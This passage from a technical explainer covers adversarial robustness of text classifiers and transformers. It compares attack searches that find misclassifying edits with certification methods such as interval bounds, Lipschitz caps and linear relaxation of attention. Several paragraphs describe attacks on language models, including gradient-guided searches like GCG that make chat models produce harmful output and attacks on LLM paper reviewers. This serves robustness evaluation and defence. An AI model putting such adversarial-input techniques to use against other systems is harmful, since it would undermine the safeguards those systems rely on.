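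Repeating the attack with smaller edit budgets can tighten the upper bound. If the attack succeeds with five edits but fails with four, the upper bound is 5, though a better search might still lower it.

The smallest useful budget is one edit. Xu and colleagues built an attack that changes a single word, choosing from the 50 words most likely to change the classifier's answer. It succeeded on 82.7% of news items and 93.5% of short film reviews. Each success shows that the distance is exactly one word, provided any word may replace any other and the original answer still applies to the edited text.

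| Search | How it limits edits | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues | stops at the first failure | an upper bound that may include unneeded edits |
| HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues | at most 10% of characters | an upper bound within the budget |
| Pseudo-dynamic programming, by Yang and colleagues | tries to minimise substitutions | a tighter upper bound, not certain to be the minimum |
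| Beam search, by Fazla and colleagues | favours few edits, then picks the closest meaning | an upper bound that may not be the lowest one found |
| RL-ATTACK, by Chen and colleagues | at most K tokens | a distance of at most K |
| One-word attack, by Xu and colleagues | one word | a distance of exactly 1 |

Reported edit rates are hard to compare because they depend on the permitted edits and the unit of counting. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) applied older attacks to scientific papers that language models were reviewing. TextFooler changed 7.6% of the characters, while an attack that rewrote sentences in another style had a rate of over 130%. A much smaller change than either attack made might have had the same effect. If several attacks use the same distance and failure set, the upper bound for a text is the lowest count that any of them achieved.

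### How to tell that an attack missed a nearer failure

The simplest check is to run a different attack. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, TextFooler succeeded on 65.2% of the news items, but only 17.0% of those successes changed a single word. It therefore found one-word failures for about 11% of all the items, compared with 82.7% for the one-word attack. For most items, TextFooler either found no failure or used more edits than necessary if any replacement word is allowed. Part of the gap comes from its restriction to synonyms, which may exclude many of the one-word failures.

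Exhaustive search gives a definite answer at small distances. Yang and colleagues checked every combination of up to four substitutions, which was feasible because each word had only a few synonyms.

For larger distances, researchers can test the attack on a problem with a known solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) did this for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They replaced the last layer of a defended classifier with one trained so that a failure was certain to exist within the permitted distance. An attack that misses this failure is too weak to support a claim that the original classifier is robust. The attacks used to evaluate 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Stronger attacks broke all 11 of those defences, nine of them before this study.

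Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because an attack that finds the planted failure may miss others that are harder to reach. The test also shows only whether the attack finds some failure within the permitted distance. To judge how tight the attack's upper bounds are, one would have to plant a failure at a known number of edits and compare that number with the attack's bound.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, came close to this with GPT-2. They used brute force to find short inputs that made the model produce a particular rare but harmless output. They then tested whether two leading attacks, ARCA and GBDA, could find inputs that produced the same output with the same number of tokens.

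| Method | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

With the original number of tokens, ARCA missed almost nine out of ten solutions. It succeeded more often when allowed more tokens, which suggests that its upper bound was too high in about a fifth of the cases, where it could find a solution only by using more tokens than necessary. In most of the other cases, it found no solution. Even the brute-force solutions may not be the shortest, because the researchers tested only a random sample of inputs when there were too many to try them all.

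Carlini and colleagues concluded that failed attacks provided little evidence about the robustness of chat models, and conjectured that better text attacks would succeed. A later gradient-guided search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, confirmed their conjecture. Chen and colleagues describe it as an early successful attack that makes such models produce harmful output. When such a search succeeds with a fixed number of added tokens, that number is an upper bound on the model's distance to failure, but fewer tokens might have been enough.

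## How can substitutions be ruled out without trying them all?

Running the classifier on every permitted edit gives an exact answer but, as the first section showed, is practical only for narrow kinds of edit. Huang and colleagues did this for small classifiers of film-review sentences and news items, allowing either synonyms from a paraphrase database or neighbouring-key typos. The largest number of variants for any test text was:

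| Texts and edits | 1 edit | Up to 2 edits | Up to 3 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, synonyms | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| Film-review sentences, typos | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| News items, typos | 722 | 260,282 | not feasible |

Exhaustive search became impractical at six synonyms or four typos per review sentence, and at three typos per news item. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed any character to be inserted, deleted or replaced, one edit could produce as many as 33,742 variants of a review sentence and 85,686 of a news item. Checking all the single-edit variants took them 15 to 29 seconds per news item and 16 to 20 minutes per article in a collection of real and fake news, and they ran out of time when they tried two edits.

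### Putting limits on every number in the network

Interval bound propagation avoids the search by calculating with ranges. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every value inside the network, valid for all permitted texts at once:

1. For each word, take the embeddings of the word and its permitted replacements. The lowest and highest value in each coordinate form a box.
2. Pass the box through an affine layer, which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up. To get the highest output, use the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. Do the reverse for the lowest output.
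3. Pass the limits through a ReLU by replacing any negative limit with zero.
4. At the end, subtract the highest possible score of each rival class from the lowest possible score of the correct class. If every result is positive, no permitted text fails.

For an output z = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where each input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, step 2 gives:

highest z = b + (sum of wᵢuᵢ over positive weights) + (sum of wᵢlᵢ over negative weights)

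The method is sound because the range at each step contains every value that a permitted text can produce there. It takes about as much computation as running the model twice, however many combinations of edits the boxes contain. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues processed 1,000 long film reviews in 5 seconds, although one review had 10^271 permitted variants. An attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

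Each position has its own box, so a successful proof covers replacements at all positions together. No permitted combination can then make the classifier fail, so the distance to failure, counted in synonym replacements, is infinite.

### A safe text that the intervals cannot certify

Suppose a text has two words, and each word's embedding is a single number. Call the numbers a and b. Each word has one synonym, so a and b can each be 1 or 2. The classifier's margin is:

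margin = ReLU(a + b) − 2.5 × ReLU(a − b)

There are only four texts to check:

| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a − b) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The lowest margin is 0.5, so the classifier is right on all four. Interval bounds put a + b between 2 and 4 and a − b between −1 and 1. The ReLUs leave the first range unchanged and cut the second to 0 to 1. The lowest margin these ranges allow is 2 − 2.5 × 1 = −0.5, so the proof fails even though the text is safe.

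The value −0.5 would need a + b = 2 and a − b = 1 at the same time, but the sum is 2 only if a and b are both 1, and the difference is 1 only if a is 2 and b is 1. Interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it stores a range for each quantity but not the fact that both depend on a and b. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes the same problem in networks that read a text token by token, where two quantities computed from one input vary independently in the proof.

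The box includes points that correspond to no word, such as a = 1.5, but it doesn't cause the problem here because the lowest margin anywhere in it is still 0.5.

One remedy is to split the box by the value of a. The intervals give a lowest margin of 2 when a is 1 and 0.5 when a is 2, so two interval calculations prove the text safe, compared with four runs for exhaustive search. But the number of cases doubles with each word that needs splitting, so if there are many such words, the method becomes enumeration again. Another remedy is to carry linear formulas in a and b through the network instead of plain ranges. The next section explains how to do this for attention.

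The lost connections also add up from step to step. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, a network stores two numbers and updates them at each token. The true effect of changing a token shrinks by about 15% per step, while the interval around it widens by 20%. After 20 more tokens, the effect is below 4% of its original size, but the interval is 38 times its original width. They also tested trained networks of an older type, in which the intervals from a tiny change to one token grew to half their maximum possible width within 25 to 44 tokens.

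Depth causes a similar problem. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable interval certificates for BERT, because the intervals widen exponentially with the number of layers. Huang and colleagues used networks with a single convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights to every short window of text, followed by a few simpler layers.

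### Allowing only a few edits

To prove that no three edits cause a failure, one needs a smaller region than a box at every position. Huang and colleagues build it from the texts with a single edit. Let x be the embeddings of the original text, and let d₁ and d₂ be the changes made by two edits at different positions. The text with both edits lies halfway between two exaggerated single edits:

x + d₁ + d₂ = ½(x + 2d₁) + ½(x + 2d₂)

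In the same way, every text with k edits is an average of k points of the form x + k·d, so the region spanned by x and all such points contains every text with up to k edits.

The highest and lowest outputs of the first layer always occur at one of these corner points. The method therefore only has to compute that layer once per corner, record the range of each output and carry those ranges through the remaining layers with ordinary interval arithmetic. For three typos in a review sentence, this replaces up to 1.4 million runs of the whole network with about 200 runs of its first layer and an interval calculation. If the proof succeeds, the lower bound on the distance is 4 typos.

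The region also contains many points that correspond to no text, and it grows with k and with the distance between a word and its replacements. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of this distance by switching to embeddings that place synonyms closer together. They could then certify up to 33.2% more reviews, with the largest gain for an ordinary classifier and one edit.

### Training a classifier so that the proof works

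Interval proofs almost always fail on classifiers trained in the usual way. Certified training addresses this by including the proof in the training objective. For each training text, it computes the worst scores that the intervals allow, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. Training then minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = (1 − κ) × loss on the original text + κ × loss on the worst scores

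The weight κ sets how much the worst case counts. Jia and colleagues start with small boxes and enlarge them gradually, because using the full boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by 5 percentage points. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof shows that no permitted edit changes the label.

They tested the method on 1,000 long film reviews and on 9,824 sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Each word had up to eight permitted replacements, chosen from its nearest neighbours in embeddings that keep words with opposite meanings apart. A separate language model removed replacements that made the text much less plausible. Any word in a review could be replaced, but in a sentence pair only words in the second sentence could be. The attack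 kept a population of 60 edited texts and repeatedly altered and combined them.

The table gives results for a convolutional network on the reviews and for a simpler network, which adds up word vectors, on the sentence pairs. "Random edits" means ordinary training on each text plus four randomly edited copies of it.

| Task | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
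| Film reviews | ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Film reviews | random edits | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Film reviews | certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Sentence pairs | ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| Sentence pairs | random edits | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| Sentence pairs | certified | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The true share of texts on which the classifier withstands every permitted edit lies between the last two columns. For the film reviews, this range is less than one percentage point wide after certified training and 35 points wide after training with random edits. These figures therefore don't show whether the second classifier is fairly robust or hardly robust.

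Huang and colleagues' exhaustive search shows that certified training makes classifiers more robust as well as easier to analyse. They compared certified training with adversarial training, which adds failing texts found by an attack to the training data. They used HotFlip, the gradient-guided search from the previous section, as the attack in both the training and the test.

| Texts and edits | Training | Unedited | Under attack | Exhaustive search |
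|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, up to 3 typos | ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Reviews, up to 3 typos | adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Reviews, up to 3 typos | certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Reviews, up to 3 synonyms | ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Reviews, up to 3 synonyms | adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Reviews, up to 3 synonyms | certified | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
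| News items, up to 2 typos | ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| News items, up to 2 typos | adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| News items, up to 2 typos | certified | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

For typos in reviews, exhaustive search shows that certified training does much better than adversarial training, although the attack alone makes adversarial training look slightly better. The attack missed failures on about half of the reviews, including one where changing "seen" to "sern" turned an unfavourable verdict into a favourable one. With synonyms there are far fewer variants to search, and the attack came within about two points of the exact result.

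Certified training makes classifiers less accurate on unedited text. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell from 89% to 81% on film reviews and from 83% to 79% on sentence pairs. The film-review classifier trained this way reached only 86% on its training data, less than the ordinary classifier achieved on reviews it had never seen. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help, but Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long.

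Jia and colleagues also added a trainable layer that transforms each word's embedding before the boxes are drawn, so that the permitted replacements fill their box more tightly. Without this layer, certified accuracy on film reviews never exceeded 52.2% in their development tests.

They also considered a much simpler guarantee, giving all interchangeable words the same embedding so that the classifier couldn't react when one replaced another. But a word's substitutes have substitutes of their own, and following these links put 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

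More recent networks have the same problem without certified training. Xie and Alanwar used similar synonym sets on the same collection of film reviews, with several small networks that were 86% to 91% accurate on unedited text. They could certify none of the reviews under synonym replacement, although accuracy under attack was as high as about 50%. In their first attempt at certified training, accuracy on unedited text was 62% to 68%. With a gradual schedule modelled on Jia and colleagues' schedule, one type of network reached about 84%, so part of the lost accuracy comes from how the training is done.

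### Capping the effect of one edit

Interval bound propagation has to repeat its calculation for each number of permitted edits, and the corner-point construction works only when all the texts have the same length. LipsLev, a method from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, also handles insertions and deletions. It divides the margin by a Lipschitz constant, here a cap on the effect of one character edit, as in the first section, where the cap was 0.8 per substitution.

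Once the constant is known, computing a certificate takes a single run of the model. But *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that the certificate has little practical use unless training also makes it large enough.

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' own constants. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves this rule in general form. Applying it to text requires a distance that works between layers, where the data are sequences of vectors instead of characters. LipsLev uses a version of edit distance in which inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them.

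The theorem covers networks that embed each character, apply one or more convolutional layers with ReLUs, add up the resulting vectors over all positions and compute the class scores from the sum. Let g(P) be the margin of the correct class y over a rival class r on text P. For any two texts P and Q:

|g(P) − g(Q)| ≤ G × lev(P, Q)

G = ‖w_y − w_r‖ × M(K₁) × … × M(K_l) × M(E)

The factors have the following meanings:

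- M(E) caps the effect of one edit on the embeddings. It is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater.
- M(Kᵢ) belongs to convolutional layer i. If the layer looks at windows of five characters, each vector enters five windows, so M(Kᵢ) adds up the maximum stretching effects of the five weight matrices.
- ‖w_y − w_r‖ measures how strongly a change in the summed vector can shift the balance between the two classes.

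The ReLUs and the sum contribute a factor of 1. Insertions do little harm, also because of the sum. An inserted character pushes all later characters one place to the right, but the network applies the same weights at every position and adds up the results, so the shift itself doesn't change the total. Only the windows that contain the new character can change it.

The certified radius is the smallest value of g(P)/G across the rival classes, rounded down. If that value is a whole number, the margin could be exactly zero at that distance, so the radius is 1 less under a definition that counts zero as a failure. Suppose M(E) is 0.5, the only convolutional layer has M(K₁) = 2, and the last factor is 0.8. Then G = 0.5 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8. A text with a margin of 3.0 has a certified radius of 3, as in the first section's example, but here the radius is counted in character edits.

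Multiplying the factors is safe but often pessimistic, because it assumes that one edit has the worst possible effect on every layer at once. For ordinary classifiers of review sentences, G was between 129 and 2,850, depending on how the researchers measured a vector's length, and they could certify none of the sentences. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by that layer's cap during training, which keeps G at 1 or below.

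Simply penalising a large G during training worked badly. With a weak penalty, the classifier stayed accurate but the researchers could certify almost nothing. With the strongest penalty, they certified 55.7% of the sentences in one setting, but accuracy on unedited text was only 56.2%, about what a classifier gets by giving every sentence the same label. Such a classifier is useless, even though it's easy to certify because edits never change its answer.

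### How much LipsLev certifies, and how fast

The next table compares LipsLev with the alternatives on the same networks, each with one convolutional layer. For each dataset, it shows the version with the highest certified accuracy at one character edit.

| Texts | Unedited | Exhaustive search, 1 edit | Intervals, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | Attack, 2 edits | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
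| News items | 74.8% | 62.1% | 29.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| Film-review sentences | 69.7% | 45.2% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| Long film reviews | 74.6% | 67.4% | 61.5% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Real and fake news | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

At one edit, exhaustive search is feasible and gives the exact answer, so neither kind of proof is needed for robustness alone. Interval proofs take slightly longer than exhaustive search, because the first part of the network still has to process every edited text, and they certify fewer texts. LipsLev does better than interval proofs on news items but much worse on long film reviews.

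LipsLev took 0.01 seconds per news item, compared with 29 seconds for exhaustive search, and 0.014 seconds per fake-news article, compared with 16 minutes. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report a speed-up of four to seven orders of magnitude, but the times they list correspond to factors of about 900 to 140,000, or three to five orders. LipsLev was also the only one of the three methods that could certify two edits.

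LipsLev certified 88.9% of 1,000 articles from the fake-news collection at one edit, 56.3% at three, 24.1% at five and 4.3% at ten. The certificates shrink quickly on the other datasets, which have much shorter texts or harder tasks. Longer texts were also easier to certify within a dataset, probably because each character matters less in them. The certified news items averaged 259 characters and the others 228.

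The capped layers reduce ordinary accuracy more than interval-based training does. On review sentences, the same kind of network reached 87.2% with ordinary training and 66.6% with the capped layers. Adding more convolutional layers lowered both ordinary and certified accuracy.

Caps of this kind also exist for synonym replacements. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) limits how steeply the output can change with each input coordinate and how quickly that steepness can change. It reports a certified accuracy of 90.7% on a Yahoo dataset, about 23% better than with a limit on steepness alone. The gain probably comes from training on both limits, because the limit on steepness in the paper's inequality already holds throughout the region, and adding a second term for its rate of change can only loosen the bound.

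Neither LipsLev nor S-GBT covers transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A tokenizer can turn one character edit into several token edits, as it did with "gopd", and LipsLev's theorem has no factor for that step. Attention, which combines information from different tokens, is a harder obstacle. Its standard form has no finite Lipschitz constant, so no single cap holds for all inputs.

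## How are bounds carried through attention?

Transformers process text with attention layers, which update each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first method for proving bounds on these networks. At each step of the calculation, the method finds simple formulas that bound the true value from above and below. Much of the later work tightens these formulas.

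### Why attention is difficult

An attention layer computes three new vectors from each token's vector, using fixed weights: a query, a key and a value. It then updates each token in three steps:

1. Multiply the token's query by the key of every token in the text, entry by entry, and add up the products. Dividing by a constant gives a score s for each token in the text.
2. Convert the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. This operation is called softmax.
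3. Multiply each token's value by its weight and add up the results.

For a text of n tokens, softmax gives token j this weight:

weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

The networks in the previous section multiply varying numbers only by fixed weights. In attention, an edit can change both a query and a key, which the layer multiplies together. Softmax then divides by a sum in which every term may vary, and the last step multiplies the attention weights by the values, both of which can vary.

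The products also explain why standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. A small change in a query entry q changes the product qk in proportion to k, and k can be arbitrarily large. But k has a minimum and a maximum within a limited region around a text, so a proof can still bound the product there.

Attention also spreads an edit through the text. Replacing one word changes one vector before the first layer, but it may change every token's vector after that layer. In the second layer, all the queries, keys and values can vary at once.

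### Formulas instead of ranges

Interval propagation stores a range for each value in the network. Linear relaxation stores two linear formulas for each value, an upper bound and a lower bound, which keep track of how the value depends on the input.

This is enough to certify the two-word example from the previous section, which intervals could not certify. Its margin was ReLU(a + b) − 2.5 × ReLU(a − b), where a and b lie between 1 and 2.

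Since a + b is always positive, its ReLU is simply a + b. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, and over that range the ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its two endpoints. This gives ReLU(a − b) ≤ (a − b + 1)/2, and therefore:

margin ≥ (a + b) − 1.25 × (a − b + 1) = 2.25b − 0.25a − 1.25

The right-hand side is lowest at a = 2 and b = 1, where it equals 0.5. The proof now succeeds, and in this case 0.5 is the exact minimum.

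### Planes above and below a product

For the product of a query entry q and a key entry k, the linear formulas describe planes. Suppose q lies between q_L and q_U, and k between k_L and k_U. Neither q − q_L nor k_U − k can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying it out gives an upper bound on qk, called upper plane A here. The other three planes follow in the same way:

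- Upper plane A: qk ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U
- Upper plane B: qk ≤ k_L·q + q_U·k − q_U·k_L
- Lower plane A: qk ≥ k_L·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_L
- Lower plane B: qk ≥ k_U·q + q_U·k − q_U·k_U

Suppose q lies between −1 and 2, and k between 0 and 3. The table compares the planes with the true product at two points:

| | q = 0.5, k = 1 | q = 0.5, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper plane A | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Upper plane B | 2 | 4 |
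| True product | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lower plane A | −1 | −2 |
| Lower plane B | −2.5 | −0.5 |

Upper plane B is closer to the true product at k = 1, and upper plane A is closer at k = 2. Each of the four planes is 2.25 away from the product on average over the rectangle of possible values. Shi and colleagues proved that no valid plane has a smaller average gap. They used the A planes everywhere because A and B tie on this measure.

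Taking the lower of the two upper planes at every point would give a tighter bound, but the crease where the planes cross would make it nonlinear. Keeping both planes as separate cases would double the number of cases with every product, and an attention layer contains thousands of products.

### One layer, step by step

Shi and colleagues let the embeddings at chosen positions move by up to a radius ε and keep the rest of the text fixed. In the first layer, the method works as follows:

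1. Write every entry of the queries, keys and values as a linear formula in the varying embeddings. These formulas are exact because the weights are fixed.
2. Bound each product of a query entry and a key entry with the A planes. Substitute the formulas from step 1 and add up the results to get an upper and a lower formula for each score.
3. Bound the exponential of each score. The curve e^s bends upwards, so the straight line between its endpoints lies above it and any tangent lies below it. The tangent point has to keep the lower bound positive, because the next step divides by a sum of these exponentials.
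4. Add up the exponentials, bound the reciprocal of the sum with another line and tangent, and use the planes to multiply each exponential by this reciprocal. This gives bounds on the attention weights.
5. Use the planes once more to multiply the weights by the values, and add up the results.
6. Continue through the rest of the layer, which consists of fixed weights and ReLUs.

Later layers work the same way, except that the queries, keys and values have separate upper and lower formulas. When an upper bound multiplies one of these by a negative number, the method has to use the lower formula, and when a lower bound does so, it has to use the upper formula.

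After the last layer, the method has a linear lower bound on the margin. The bound's minimum over the region is its value at the original text minus the radius ε times a measure of the bound's steepness. If this minimum is positive, no point in the region fails. Repeating the calculation with larger and smaller values of ε gives the largest radius the method can certify.

### Working forwards and backwards

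There are two ways to combine the formulas from different layers. A forward pass turns the bounds on one layer into bounds on the next. A backward pass starts with a later value, writes it in terms of the previous layer, and keeps substituting until it reaches the input.

The backward pass usually gives tighter bounds because errors can cancel. Suppose a hidden value h lies between x and x + 1, where x is an input, and the network later computes u = h + 5, v = h and then u − v. A forward pass puts u between x + 5 and x + 6, and v between x and x + 1, so it puts u − v between 4 and 6. A backward pass first writes u − v as (h + 5) − h, which is 5 for any h.

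A backward pass through attention is slow, though, because it has to track how each output position depends on every input position. Shi and colleagues therefore go forwards inside attention, where the formulas refer only to the few edited positions, and backwards through the other parts of the network. This reduces the number of coefficient tables by a factor proportional to the length of the text. They compared the three options on small models trained on Yelp reviews, with one word's embedding varying:

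| Method | Average certified radius | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12.4 seconds |
| Backward only | 0.947 | 140.4 seconds |
| Mixed | 0.946 | 26.0 seconds |

The mixed method lost almost no precision on these models and was more than five times as fast as the backward pass.

### How depth weakens the bounds

In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues trained transformers with one to three layers to tell favourable from unfavourable reviews. They varied one position at a time in ten correctly classified sentences per model. For comparison, they got an upper bound by trying every word in the vocabulary at that position and recording the distance to the nearest one that changed the answer. The table gives averages, measured as straight-line distance between embeddings.

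| Texts | Layers | Certified radius | Distance to nearest failing word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp reviews | 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| Film-review sentences | 1 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| Film-review sentences | 2 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| Film-review sentences | 3 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

With three layers, the certified radius for Yelp reviews is 7% of the distance to the nearest failing word. That distance hardly changes with depth, so the radii probably shrink mainly because the proofs get looser. Looser proofs may not explain the whole gap, however, because the proof also has to rule out failures at points between words, which the vocabulary search can't find.

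Intervals did far worse. Their average radius for Yelp reviews was about 0.0003 with one layer and less than a billionth with three.

The proof is also easier because these transformers don't divide each token's vector by the standard deviation of its entries, as standard transformers do. The standard deviation depends on squared differences from the mean. If such a difference can be either positive or negative, the linear lower bound on its square is zero. When this happens for many entries, the proof has to allow for division by a very small number, and the bounds become very wide.

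Shi and colleagues removed this division, and accuracy on Yelp reviews barely changed, at 91.5% compared with 91.7%. The one-layer model's certified radius was about 0.1% of the distance to the nearest failing word with the division and 48% without it.

### Tighter bounds on softmax

The step-by-step method approximates softmax several times, and each approximation adds slack. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces this slack by approximating softmax with a line or plane only once, at the end.

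With two tokens, the softmax weight of one of them is 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the other token's score minus its own. If d lies between −2 and 2, the weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88, and at d = 0 it is exactly 0.5. The formulas from Wei and colleagues give these bounds at d = 0:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lines at every step | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Curved bounds on the exponential and reciprocal | 0.21 | 0.79 |
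| Curved bounds using logarithms | 0.32 | 0.67 |

The upper bound of 0.91 is looser than a constant bound of 0.88, which the weight never exceeds in the range. Wei and colleagues also found that this kind of upper bound was often looser than a constant one in tests with random inputs.

Linear relaxation can't use the curved bounds directly, but it can use their tangents. The lower bounds are convex and the upper bounds are concave, so a tangent to either is a valid linear bound. The tangent is as tight as the curve at the point where they touch.

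The improvement was large for images and small for text. For a medium-sized attention network that reads handwritten digits, the new bounds raised the share of certified images from 30.0% to as much as 71.6% when each pixel could change by about five brightness levels out of 256. For a film-review transformer with 74% accuracy, they raised the certified share from 26.4% to 28.2% at the largest radius tested and made no difference at the two smallest. Wei and colleagues left the bounds on products unchanged, so these may cause most of the remaining looseness in the text model's bounds.

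### Keeping track of shared causes

The planes treat q and k as independent, even when both depend on the same edit. Suppose an edit moves an embedding by an amount e between −1 and 1, and that q = 1 + e and k = 2 − e, so q is largest when k is smallest. The true product, 2 + e − e², lies between 0 and 2.25. Separate intervals for q and k put the product between 0 and 6, because they include the case where q = 2 and k = 3, which no single value of e can produce.

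A zonotope describes a set of values and preserves this connection. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines it as a centre plus a set of directions, called generators. A point can move along each generator by any amount between −1 and 1, and several quantities can share a generator. In the example, q is centred at 1 and k at 2, and e moves them in opposite directions.

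Additions and multiplications by fixed weights keep this form exactly. The product contains e², which doesn't fit the form, but e² lies between 0 and 1, so we can write it as 0.5 + 0.5f, where f is a new generator. The product becomes 1.5 + e − 0.5f, which lies between 0 and 3. This upper limit is much closer to the true maximum than the 6 that intervals give.

Each such approximation adds a generator, so the calculation slows down as it moves through the network. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to remove some generators from time to time. This makes the set larger but keeps the proof sound.

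*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepT, a verifier built on this idea. Ordinary generators vary independently, which suits a limit on the change to each entry of an embedding. DeepT adds generators that share a single limit on their combined size, so it can also handle limits on the total change or on straight-line distance. It also uses the fact that the attention weights add up to 1. Wei and colleagues point out that Shi and colleagues' method ignores this fact.

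Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. But *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) states that DeepT is faster than Shi and colleagues' backward method but does not certify more. Both statements could be true if the 28-fold gain was measured against the mixed method, which may lose more precision in deeper networks than it did in the small models above.

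Tracking shared causes doesn't stop the errors from growing with depth. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested an extension of zonotopes on a small synthetic transformer, carrying the sets through layer by layer. At a radius of 0.005, the method certified 12.5% of cases at the second layer and none at the third. An alternative that replaces all the earlier layers with a single linear approximation certified every case, but it estimates the approximation's error from 30 sampled points. Like the CLEVER score, it therefore gives an estimate rather than a proof.

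### Blending the two planes

Two methods from 2026 improve the planes themselves. A weighted average of two valid upper bounds is also a valid upper bound. For any weight α between 0 and 1, this gives:

qk ≤ (1 − α) × upper plane A + α × upper plane B

In the example with q = 1 + e and k = 2 − e, upper plane A becomes 3 + 3e, which can reach 6. Upper plane B becomes 3 − e, which can reach 4. With α = 0.75, the terms in e cancel and the bound is exactly 3 for every e. The blend is therefore tighter than either plane alone and gives the same upper limit as the zonotope.

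Huang, Wei and colleagues point out that all these blends have the same average gap as the original planes, so the average gap can't be used to choose among them. The proof depends on the gap at the point where the classifier comes closest to failing. Nobody knows that point in advance, so they adjust the blending weights by gradient descent to make the proven margin as large as possible.

They tested the method on the same kinds of one- to three-layer transformers as Shi and colleagues. It certified a larger radius than the unblended planes in more than 85% of cases, but the average gain was only 0.3% to 10%, depending on the model and the distance measure. A proof for a three-layer model at one fixed radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 before. They also tried planes that touch a curved bound on the product, but these usually worked less well.

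Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, reached the same blends by another route and called their method BuFFeT. The lower of the two upper planes equals A − ReLU(A − B). Replacing ReLU(x) with α·x, which never exceeds it when α is between 0 and 1, turns this expression into the blend. Verifiers already have several ways of choosing such a slope for the ReLUs in ordinary networks, and BuFFeT borrows two of them:

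- The rule-based version calculates how far A can rise above B and how far it can fall below it. It then uses whichever plane should leave less slack, so α is always 0 or 1.
- The optimised version adjusts every α by gradient descent and stops as soon as the proven margin is positive.

In the example, the rule-based version could do no better than an upper limit of 4, while the optimised version could find 3.

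Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on ten models with 140 tasks each. Eight were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. Each task was to find how far a single word's embedding could move before the proof failed. They compared BuFFeT's results with those of Shi and colleagues' mixed method.

| Model | Largest gain, rule-based | Largest gain, optimised | Time per film-review task: earlier method | Time: rule-based | Time: optimised |
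|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | little or none | little or none | 0.06 seconds | 0.09 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| Six layers | 1.8 times the radius | 3.6 times the radius | 11 seconds | 13 seconds | 16 minutes |

For TinyBERT, the gain reached about 2.7 times the earlier radius. Deeper models benefit more because each layer's tighter bounds also narrow the ranges the next layer starts from. The optimised version did worse than the earlier method on only one task, and the rule-based version did worse on a few.

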